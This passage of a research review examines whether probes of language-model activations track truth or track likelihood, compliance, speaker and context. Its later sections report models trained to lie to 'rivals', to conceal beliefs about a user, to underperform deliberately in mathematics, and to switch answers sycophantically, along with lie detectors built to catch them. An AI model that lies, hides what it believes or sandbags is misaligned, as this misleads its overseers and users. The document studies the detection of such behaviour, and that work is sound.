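Von Klinski and colleagues designed their own probe to avoid these failures. They started with plain and negated statements about cities, translations and the symbols of chemical elements, then added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In one prompt, they told the model always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted "Yes" and "No" in turn and labelled "Yes" as correct, although the model gave "No" more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

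This makes both likelihood and compliance useless as shortcuts during training. The perfect scores on the three sets are therefore less impressive, and von Klinski and colleagues say the scores should surprise nobody. On Llama, the additional questions raised the score on the compliance set from 0.105 to 1.000 and on the character set from 0.791 to 1.000. They did not change the score on the likelihood set, which was already 1.000 in the chat-formatted version without them.

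The researchers also tested all the probes on 8,916 responses, half of them from models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther. The true answers came from the ordinary assistant and were more probable than the false ones in 83% of pairs. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, the AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe on Llama fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Placing both after the ordinary assistant's prompt gave 0.991, so inserting answers that the model would not have given does not explain the drop.

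The character's prompt should make the false answers more probable, because the model produced them under that prompt, but the researchers did not report likelihoods for this setup. The false answers also comply with the prompt and match the character's belief, so the fall in scores cannot be attributed specifically to probability, compliance or belief. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three special sets but fell to 0.171 in this setup, so it must have depended on some further property that none of the three sets isolates.

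*The Truth Was Never Gone*, another paper from September 2026, explains how training data can produce such failures. It studied probes fitted only on cases in which the model does what the context prescribes. In those cases truth and the prescribed answer determine each other exactly, so testing on similar cases cannot show which one a probe reads. Probes fitted on a mixture of contexts recovered the true value with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer of the main model studied, which shows that it was still present in the activations. These probes also had labelled counterexamples and more training data, and the paper leaves a comparison with equal amounts of data to future work.

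### Probes against the model's own answers

Researchers can test whether a probe finds correct answers that the model's probabilities miss, instead of choosing statements on which truth and likelihood disagree. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cognitive Dissonance* with two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For yes-or-no questions and factual claims, they took the probabilities of "true" and "false" after the question and rescaled them to add up to 1. For science questions, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. They then trained a linear probe on questions paired with answers. The table gives the percentage each method got right.

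| Questions | GPT2-XL's answer | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J's answer | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| Factual claims (CREAK) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes were always more accurate than the model's answers, but on the first two datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain questions. In a typical case, the probe was unsure while the model confidently gave the wrong answer. Only the factual claims produced a significant number of cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on those claims.

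Better calibration can't fully explain a difference in accuracy. Lowering a model's probability for a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.6 improves its calibration if it is often wrong, but the wrong answer is still the more probable one. The probe must also have used information that changed the answer in some close cases. Combining the two methods confirmed that neither captured all the useful information, since a weighted average of their probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions from 88.6% to 90.5%.

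The comparison also favoured the probes, which learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on questions with true answers, its answers beat the probe of the original model by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on factual claims, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on general questions. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment, and on factual claims the models' answers were barely better than guessing. They think a better prompt would probably have changed those results considerably.

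Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used several output scores to make the comparison harder for the probe to win. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks answers. If A is the set of correct answers to a question and W the set of plausible wrong ones, then

K = (number of pairs, one answer from A and one from W, in which the correct one scores higher) / (|A| × |W|).

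Two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, and a score that ranks five of them correctly has K = 0.83. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states gives a clearly higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities.

The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers, and another language model judged which were correct. It compared three output scores: the probability of the whole answer given the question, that probability corrected for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions.

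The probe ranked answers better than every output score in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it by hand. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score improved accuracy by 12% compared with always picking the most probable next token.

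These results are evidence against the idea that the probe merely measures the probability of the answer or of "True" after it. However, the definition requires a comparison with every output score, which these results do not provide, and a different prompt could produce a better score. The probe again had labelled examples to learn from. The size of the gap may also depend on the questions. On the simple statements that Haller and colleagues used, P(True) with six worked examples in the prompt matched the probes at 0.96 or above.

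### A parallel from grammar

Linguists face the same problem with grammaticality, because grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained probes of the kind Marks and Tegmark used on 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, they took the grammatical training sentences from the least probable fifth of the available sentences and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth, with probability measured over the whole string. They then tested the probes on kinds of grammatical error that were absent from the training data. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and should have failed on the test sentences, because the models usually assign higher probability to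 the grammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and nearly all the probes that had worked with ordinary training data still worked, except in the smallest models. In a separate experiment, about 11% of the probes trained on grammar also separated sentences by other properties, such as plausibility or truth, so the grammar signal is not completely independent of them. The probes detected some kinds of grammatical error better than probabilities did, and others worse.

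## Experiments that change the speaker or the context

An atlas will almost certainly print "The capital of Australia is Canberra", while a character who lies about geography will almost never say it. The choice of speaker changes the probability of the sentence, but it is no evidence about Australia, so credence that Canberra is the capital should stay the same. Researchers can test an internal signal this way by keeping the claim fixed, changing who is speaking and checking whether the signal moves. With made-up numbers, the expected pattern is:

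| Quantity | An atlas is speaking | A liar is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that this speaker says "Canberra" | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Forecast that a separate, reliable source would say "Canberra" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Credence that Canberra is the capital | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A signal that collapses in the right-hand column depends on the speaker, but one that stays the same could be either a credence or a forecast of what a reliable source would say, because neither of those changes.

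Context is sometimes evidence, and credence should then change. If someone has a credence of 0.5 in an obscure claim and hears a speaker assert it, the credence should rise to 0.9 if the speaker is right 90% of the time and fall to 0.1 if the speaker is wrong 90% of the time. For a claim that starts at 0.99, the second speaker's assertion should lower the credence only to 0.92. The test therefore works best on facts the model has already firmly stored.

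### Premises affirmed and denied

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) examined how probes respond to evidence in the context. They took school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and offered two answers, in this case December and June. They placed a premise before the answer, such as "December is during the winter for New York", and said it was either correct or incorrect.

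A probe's reading of the answer could respond to this in several ways. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.98 in the premise, and would give "December" 0.95 if the premise were true and 0.10 if it were false. A model that treats the context as true should give 0.95 after the affirmed premise and 0.10 after the denied one. Schouten and colleagues call this a conditional belief. A model that relies on its own credence in the premise should give 0.93 in both cases (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10), which they call a marginal belief. They count both as legitimate. A prior belief would ignore the premise.

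They also used descriptions of pictures that the model could not see. For example, the premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the claim "The children are wet". The table gives the average output of linear probes on Llama-2-7B for claims that the premise supports and claims that it contradicts.

| Material and training of the probe | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise denied | Contradicted, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed |
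|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, no premises in training | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Science, affirmed premises in training | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pictures, no premises in training | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Pictures, affirmed premises in training | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

On the science questions, denying the premise moved the output towards the middle, which is reasonable for a reader who trusts the context, since a denied premise no longer supports the answer. The results for pictures are harder to justify. A model that has not seen the picture has no independent knowledge of it, yet the probe trained with premises still gave supported claims a score of 0.81 after the description had been called incorrect. The mention of children and water may be enough to raise the score for "wet". Some of the effect could also come from the claims themselves, because one can often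 predict the labels in this dataset without reading the premise.

Text that has no bearing on the claim caused clearer errors. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters, and compared the resulting shift with the shift that a relevant premise produces:

error = |p(claim after irrelevant text) − p(claim alone)| / |p(claim after affirmed premise) − p(claim alone)|.

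An error of 1 means that irrelevant text moved the probe as much as relevant text. For the science probe trained without premises, the average error was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. Training with affirmed premises lowered these to 0.52 and 0.58, which is still far from zero. Random characters are not evidence about the length of New York's days, so they should not change the probe's output. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) similarly found that relevant context changed the truth direction more than random context in most cases, but not all.

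Schouten and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the signal. In Llama-2-13B, they pushed the activations of an affirmed premise towards "false" along the probe's direction, then used the same probe to score the claim that followed. Scores fell by at most about ten percentage points for claims the premise supported, and rose for claims it contradicted. If the model had merely copied the shift from premise to claim, both scores would have fallen, so the model appears to use the direction in inference. But the experiment measured only the probe's score for the claim, not what the model would go on to write.

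### Opposite day

An instruction to answer wrongly is a cleaner change of speaker than the premises were, because it has no bearing on whether the claims are true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed by a right or wrong answer. They then told the model that it was opposite day and added two examples of reversed answers, including one that the Earth is a million times the size of the Sun. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, as the instruction required. The probe also now scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

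The prompt contained no evidence about sound or space, so the probe failed the test. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that it had never measured factuality. The probe could have learned to detect the answer an assistant is supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is also the factual one.

### Why truthful examples cannot identify truth

*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines this suspicion using a game. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should give the true bit if the user is an ally and the opposite bit if the user is a rival.

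| | Ally, bit is 1 | Ally, bit is 0 | Rival, bit is 1 | Rival, bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the two ally columns, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a "truth probe" and an "answer probe" trained on ally conversations are the same probe. In the rival columns, the two labels are always opposite, so if a probe's AUROC for the true bit is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. If the model always gives the prescribed answer, its actual answer is also aliased with the truth.

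The main model was a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reinforcement learning to lie to rivals, and it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At its final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Training had not erased or hidden the true bit, which was still readable by the probes trained on both kinds of conversation, whose perfect scores were described earlier.

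Those probes can't have worked by combining the prescribed answer with the user's identity. The true bit is 1 when the answer is 1 and the user is an ally, or when the answer is 0 and the user is a rival. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of the two facts separates these cases from the other two. The activations must therefore have contained more information about the bit.

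The probe's signal could have been a leftover copy of the prompt, which stated the bit. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the numbers of items in two queues. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay counts against simple copying. However, none of the models that had to infer the bit lied to rivals reliably, so the full contrast has been shown only when the prompt states the bit.

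One probe of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on conversations with one set of instructions, and a second on conversations with different instructions. When tested on conversations with the first set, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the second had 0.986.

A probe could read the bit, but nothing showed that the models used this representation of it. When the researcher added the direction from mixed training to the activations of the lying Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a model that lied because of instructions, the direction learned from allies alone changed the answers far more than the better truth direction did. The truth direction had a large effect on a version of Qwen2.5-14B at a stronger dose, but the push was the same on every trial, so it may only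 have favoured the answer "1".

### Conversations and roles

Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy as in the game, adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data. The probe then had to find a direction on which right answers scored higher with or without the opposite-day instruction. They then replayed two scripted conversations to the model. In one, a language model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

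The probe's scores for general questions hardly changed, but for questions about the topic of each conversation, non-factual answers now scored higher than factual ones. The model's own answers to the questions about chakras fell from 78% correct to 0%, while its accuracy on general science stayed at 95%. The effect of false statements on Llama-3-8B, described earlier, was also measured within a single subject, so neither result has to involve a general switch from truth to falsehood.

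Lampinen and colleagues tried a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth with whichever side the model was playing. Each turn adds an argument, but the earlier arguments remain in the text, so a credence should not reverse every time the speaker changes. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun changed the scores very little, as it should have. These results fit the explanation that the model is following a role better than the explanation that it has updated on evidence. However, the "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" may refer to the character who is speaking, in which case the same sentence makes a different claim on each side of the argument.

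The inversion was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, so a larger model can do worse on this test. It remains unclear whether any of the models uses the signal, because the researchers read it after inserting the answer, too late for it to influence that answer. In separate experiments they steered the model before it answered, and the same steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

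### When a true statement counts as a lie

Adding more kinds of context to the training data is an obvious next step. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, did this on a larger scale with Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
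- logical, such as what follows from "A implies B" and "B implies C"
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as whether a described action is wrong.

Probes trained on any one of the five types worked well on the others. To test whether the probes detect truth or what the user expects, Ying and colleagues built an "expectation-inverted" set, in which statements follow the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". As with the role-playing flat-earther, the answer that fits the character is also the one that complies with the prompt. On this set, the probes had AUROCs of around 0.55.

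Ying and colleagues count a true statement in this set as a lie, because the user asked for false ones. A probe that tracked truth regardless of the speaker would therefore score near 0, and one that tracked the expected answer would score near 1. A score of 0.55 means that the prompt almost eliminated the separation between true and false statements on these probes. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, or 0.72 with its labels reversed, so the two settings do share some information.

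A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best probe trained for that set. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that training on a single set fails to find it. But to succeed on every set, a probe must rank false statements above true ones in the inverted set and true statements above false ones in the others. A signal for "the answer this user expects" would produce the same rankings. Most of the ordinary statements followed the request "Please tell me a fact", which makes the true statement the expected one. The combined probe's success on the inverted set, at least, is therefore no evidence of a truth signal that stays stable across speakers.

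The same probes did no better at detecting sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics exam questions. They then asked each question again, adding a biography of an expert user, such as a Stanford physics professor, who preferred a particular option. If the model switched to the user's option, they labelled the new answer a lie.

The context here is evidence about the answer. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in option A, with the rest spread evenly over three others, and a professor who is right 90% of the time chooses D. The model's credence in D should rise from 0.13 to 0.81. If it had started at 0.99 for A, its credence in D should reach only 0.08. Llama switched on 8.5% of questions, and less often when it had been more confident, as one would also expect if it were updating reasonably. Some of the "lies" may therefore be honest changes of mind,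 which a truth probe would be right not to flag. Results were similar for only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, but the problem remains, because someone can also reasonably abandon a correct answer when an expert disagrees.

Training the base model as an assistant widened the gap. In a comparison that left out the ethical statements, probes scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the assistant.

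Ying and colleagues also tested whether a Llama model with 8 billion parameters uses truth directions to answer questions. They added the directions to the model's computation and measured the change in log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer) on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction, which they had extracted without the inverted set, lowered the difference by 0.07. So the model seems to make slight use of some of the specific directions. The general direction can be read from the model, but there is no sign that it helps the model answer correctly.

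### Lying that comes from training

Developers can also change the speaker by training the model, which leaves no sign of the change in the prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares this with changing the speaker through the prompt. The paper defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, which makes it hard to tell whether a model trained to say false things is lying. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex.

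To get firmer evidence of belief, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. One version reasons that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. It also uses the feminine "allée" when translating the user's sentence about going to a bakery into French, a task unlike those in its training. On such indirect tasks, the versions with a secret about gender used that secret 60% of the time for one Qwen model and 78% for the other.

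The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing gets 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
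| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary responses. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. The first probe therefore still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, although its threshold had become almost useless.

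The comparison also changes the kind of lie. The prompted lies were about trivia, while the trained ones concealed things such as a belief about the user or deliberate underperformance in mathematics. To test whether this mattered, Cooney and colleagues gave the original models the secrets about gender as instructions, without training. The first and third detectors were still near chance, so the kind of lie may explain their failure. Only the "Did you lie?" probe kept its accuracy, at 0.85, so training probably caused its decline in the trained models.

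A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They measured detection without altering the activations, so the signal that the "Did you lie?" probe still picks up may play no part in producing the lie.

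## What each experimental result shows on each view

An experiment can show that a probe does not follow text probability and still leave open whether it follows a conditional text probability. Suppose researchers collect 400 statements, half with high text probability and half with low. In each half, the model has a credence of 0.9 in 100 statements and 0.1 in the other 100, and these made-up credences are calibrated:

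| Text probability | Credence | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| High | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |
| Low | 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| Low | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |

The probable and improbable halves each contain 100 true and 100 false statements, so truth and text probability are uncorrelated. A probe that reads text probability classifies all 200 probable statements as true and all 200 improbable ones as false, so it classifies 100 correctly in each half, or 50%. A probe that reads credence classifies a statement as true if the credence is above 0.5. It classifies 180 correctly in each half, or 90%.

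If a probe scores 90%, the researchers can reject the hypothesis that it reads text probability, but text probability could still influence its output. Suppose the output is the credence plus 0.3 for every probable statement. The two groups of probable statements then get 1.2 and 0.4, the two improbable groups get 0.9 and 0.1, and any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.9 still classifies 90% of the statements correctly. Comparing the average outputs for probable and improbable statements would reveal the influence.

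This result does not count against the identity view. If a source is right 95% of the time, a credence of 0.9 in a claim gives a forecast of 0.86 that the source will assert it, and a credence of 0.1 gives a forecast of 0.14. Because the forecast rises and falls with the credence, a probe that reads the forecast sorts all 400 statements exactly as a probe that reads the credence does. Adding statements or making truth and text probability negatively correlated would not help tell the two probes apart.

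### A thousand claims with the same credence

A test of the identity view has to hold the conditional probability itself fixed. Suppose a calibrated measure of the model's credence gives 0.8 for each of 1,000 claims, so 800 of them are true. A probe that reads only this number gives every claim the same score, so it ranks true claims above false ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy would be misleading here, because classifying every claim as true is right 80% of the time.

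Now suppose another probe scores 500 of the claims high and 500 low, and that 475 of the high-scoring claims and 325 of the low-scoring ones are true. The probe's AUROC is 0.73. The measure of credence had lumped together claims that are true 95% of the time and claims that are true 65% of the time. A calibrated measure can do this, as does the forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Knowing the probe's score lowers the average uncertainty about whether a claim is true from 0.72 bits to 0.61.

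The activations therefore contain information that this measure of confidence missed, but the model may not have a second, better credence. The 500 high-scoring claims might be about geography and the rest about medicine. In that case, the probe gets the subject from the activations and learns from the labelled examples that claims about geography are true more often. Researchers can check for this by comparing true and false claims about the same subject.

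The stated probability could also be a noisy measure of the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder compared a single stated probability with the latent belief they had inferred from many outputs. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the latent belief's predictive performance, but in weak models it was a much worse summary. Claims to which a weak model assigns 80% may therefore differ a good deal in the inferred belief. A probe could outperform the stated probability just by measuring that belief with less noise.

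### Naming the condition in advance

A defender of the identity view can reply that the researchers should have used the condition "a source that is reliable on this subject is writing" rather than "a reliable source is writing". The forecasts would then have been close to 0.95 for geography and 0.65 for medicine, and the probe would no longer do better. If researchers later find a difference between claims about capitals and claims about rivers, the defender can add that to the condition too, and each change is reasonable in itself.

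The series of changes ends with a condition that includes everything the model encodes. Let h be the activations, and let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A probe's expected log loss cannot fall below H(Y | h), and it reaches this limit only if the probe outputs P(Y = 1 | h). If the condition includes h and the source never errs, the probability that the source asserts the claim is also P(Y = 1 | h), so no probe that reads h can do better, whatever the model represents. A model that had memorised word frequencies and one that had a detailed representation of the world would both be consistent with this form of the identity view, so no experiment of this kind can refute it.

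Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a way to measure what activations add to a baseline B. They train one probe on B alone and another on B together with the activations, and subtract the performance of the first from that of the second. With log loss, the difference estimates

gain = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h).

In the example of the thousand claims, the gain is 0.72 − 0.61 = 0.11 bits. If the defender includes h in the baseline, the gain is always zero. It is also zero if the baseline is the full prompt and the probes may use any function, because the model computes its activations from the prompt. To avoid this, Hewitt and colleagues limit which functions a probe may use. For example, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a simple classifier can find the topic only in the original.

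The identity view becomes testable if its defender fixes the model, the question, the speaker, the words that count as agreement and the formula that combines their probabilities before the experiment. The defender could use the normalised bridge principle that Keeling and Street examined, the assent formula of Hofweber and colleagues, or the probability of "Yes" in a text presented as an encyclopedia's answer. The view then predicts that, on new claims, the model's activations add no information about truth beyond the chosen probability.

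Conditional probing suits this test because it also trains a probe on the named probability, so merely correcting that probability's scale doesn't count as information added by the activations. It can also find information that comparing two separate scores would miss. Suppose the named probability classifies 80% of claims correctly and a probe of the activations classifies 78% correctly. If the two make different mistakes, a probe that receives both might reach 85%, even though the activations seem to add nothing when the two are scored separately.

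The exact question matters a great deal. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models evidence about a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with no preference among the possible biases and sees k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of

P(heads) = (k + 1) / (n + 2),

and also expects this share of heads in the next hundred tosses. The models gave different answers depending on what they had to produce. When Llama-3.1-8B continued a record of 64 tosses, its probability for heads followed the share of heads in the record with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means that it followed exactly. When a source told it the coin's bias, the slope was only 0.01.

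The models' estimates of the number of heads in a hundred tosses showed the reverse pattern. In the three smallest models, the estimates followed a stated bias or a summary of the counts much more closely than a record of 64 tosses, for which the slopes were between 0.02 and 0.32. A version of the identity view about the probability of the next toss is therefore a different hypothesis from a version about the estimate, and results from the same model could refute one and not the other.

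The baseline matters just as much when researchers claim that a probe has found something extra. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a model's activations early in its response, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a few surface features of the text and 0.641 for a classifier based on the words it contained. But the probe did not beat every fine-tuned language model that was given the same text. An identity view would therefore fail this test if its baseline were only the surface features, but not if its baseline were the strongest text-based predictor.

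The claims must also leave the probe something to add. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes reading each score against a floor, which is what the baseline predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the named probability already identifies nearly all the true claims, the floor and ceiling almost coincide, and a tie with the probe is no evidence for the identity view. The ceiling can also fall. In one controlled test on statistical data, a probe explained 64% of the variation in its target on familiar data and 40% on unfamiliar data, but the ceiling fell from 82% to 47%, so the share recovered changed little, from 78% to 82%. Likewise, a probe that scores worse on harder claims may be reading the same signal from inputs that contain less information.

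### Five outcomes and four views

In the table, an outcome supports a view if the view gives more reason to expect it than most rival views do, and counts against the view if it gives less. Otherwise, the outcome is neutral. The table uses the version of the identity view that includes its condition.

| Outcome | Identity view | Latent-variable view | Proxy view | Text-only view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
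| The probe follows truth against text probability | Silent: a forecast for a reliable source gives the same scores | Silent: a truth variable would do this, but so would the forecast | Silent: trusted texts also contradict popular errors | Counts against: the simplest signal about word sequences has failed |
| The probe follows text probability against truth | Silent: the forecast may be elsewhere in the activations | Silent: a truth variable may be elsewhere in the activations | Silent: a signal for trusted texts may be elsewhere | Supports: the view expects nothing else to be there |
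| The signal is stable across speakers | Silent: the forecast for a separate source does not change | Silent: the facts do not change, but neither does the forecast | Silent: what trusted texts say does not change | Counts against: the probability of the words does change |
| The probe beats the named conditional probability | Counts against: the credence should contain nothing more | Supports: a separate variable can hold more than one forecast | Silent: one question may draw out only part of what trusted texts say | Silent: the extra information may be about subject or style |
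| Steering changes the model's answers | Silent: moving the forecast could change them too | Supports: the view says that predictions use the variable | Silent: the model could be using what trusted texts say | Silent: changing any state that feeds the output can change the words |

If a probe follows truth when truth and text probability conflict, or stays stable across speakers, that result counts against only the text-only view. A defender of that view can still reply that the signal marks unusual pairings of words rather than the probability of the sentence. If a probe follows text probability instead, the probe may be at fault, because its training data may have rewarded the wrong signal. Repeated failures by probes with better training data would begin to count against the other three views, which all predict that a better signal exists.

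Steering results matter most to the latent-variable view, on which a truth signal exists because it helps prediction. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction only by what a probe can read from it, so their general direction qualifies even though steering with it did not help the model answer correctly. On the latent-variable view, that result is a reason to doubt that this direction is the truth signal that helps prediction.

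Steering can also change a model's answer without making that answer as resistant to new evidence as it should be. Li and colleagues altered activations so that models gave the prediction that a different record of tosses would have produced. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses undid the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. An ideal observer that had already seen 64 tosses would have kept about 80% of the difference (66/82) after sixteen more. In a model with a different architecture, the change persisted.

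No outcome in the table counts against the proxy view. Evidence against it could come only from claims on which truth and trusted opinion differ, and researchers would have to know which of those claims are true.

### Labels and the people who write them

A label records what someone believes. Suppose people label 1,000 statements honestly and get 10 wrong. A probe that reads truth perfectly agrees with 990 of the labels, while a probe that reads the labellers' beliefs agrees with all 1,000. If the labellers discover and correct their mistakes, their beliefs change along with the labels, so the second probe still agrees with all 1,000. So no labelled set, however large or carefully labelled, can favour truth over what the labellers believe at the time.

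Some datasets also tie the labels to the model's own answers. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, discarded every question about role-playing characters on which the ordinary assistant disagreed with the accepted answer. This suited their aim of testing whether probes recover what a model demonstrably knows. But on the remaining questions, the truth, the label and the assistant's usual answer are always the same, so a perfect score is no evidence against an identity view whose condition is "the ordinary assistant is answering".

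A model has no direct access to the labellers' beliefs. It can match them because it learned from texts that express the same beliefs, or because it inferred the facts those beliefs depend on. Researchers can prevent the first by using labels based on evidence that no training text reported. If a probe still matches the labels, it is unlikely to reflect existing opinion, although the model could share a mistaken method with the labellers.

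### Claims settled after training

Researchers can get such labels by freezing a model, recording a probe's scores for claims about the future, such as that a bill will pass by June, and labeling the claims once the outcomes are known. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, provide a measure of informed opinion at the time the scores are recorded.

Suppose a market gives each of 200 events a probability of 0.5, while the probe gives each of them 0.7. If 140 of the events happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of the probe's figure is

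(0.7 / 0.5)¹⁴⁰ × (0.3 / 0.5)⁶⁰ ≈ 14 million,

assuming that the events are independent. This would be strong evidence that the probe was not reading informed opinion at the time. It would not separate truth from a forecast of what next year's newspapers will say, since a reliable newspaper will report the same 140 events.

*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) tried this with output probabilities, generating forecasts in February 2024 and checking them in October 2024. An automated fact checker decided which events had happened, so even these labels depended on a source that could be wrong. To test an internal signal this way, researchers would also have to save the activations when they made the forecasts, and compare a probe with both the market and a specified conditional probability.

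The main practical danger is that the outcome is already in the model's training data. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT dated the end of its training data to September 2021 but correctly answered a question about 2022. Uneven outcomes can also mislead. In one of that study's sets of market events, 211 of 351 did not happen, so always answering "no" would be right 60% of the time.

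*SocietyBench* (2026) deals with leaks by replacing every name and shifting every date, so that the model cannot identify the real event. The model receives the events up to a cut-off and estimates the probability that another event happens within a given period. Changing the names and dates makes old events usable, but it also removes the link to what the model has learned about the actual people and places. A probe tested on such material would show what the model infers from the description, and little about the facts stored in its parameters.

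### Unpublished measurements

Researchers could also use unpublished measurements to label claims as true or false. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 new compounds and records whether each melts below 100 °C. Chemists' usual rule predicts 900 of the results correctly. A probe gets 850 of those 900 right, and also 60 of the 100 that the rule gets wrong. The probe can't just be reproducing the rule with random errors, because it errs on about 6% of the 900, and that error rate would make it right on only about 6 of the 100. The model would have had to combine information from its training texts in a way that the rule does not.

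Getting nearly all of the 100 wrong would be much less informative, and so would agreeing with the 1980 view of ulcers. A model that learned chemistry from chemists' texts would probably make many of their mistakes even if it tracked melting points as well as it could.

As with later events, success counts against the version of the proxy view in which the signal follows current opinion. A defender of the identity view can name the laboratory's future report as the condition. Whether the view passes then depends on how the defender proposes to get that forecast from the model, since the report does not yet exist and the people who will write it have no record that could appear in a prompt.

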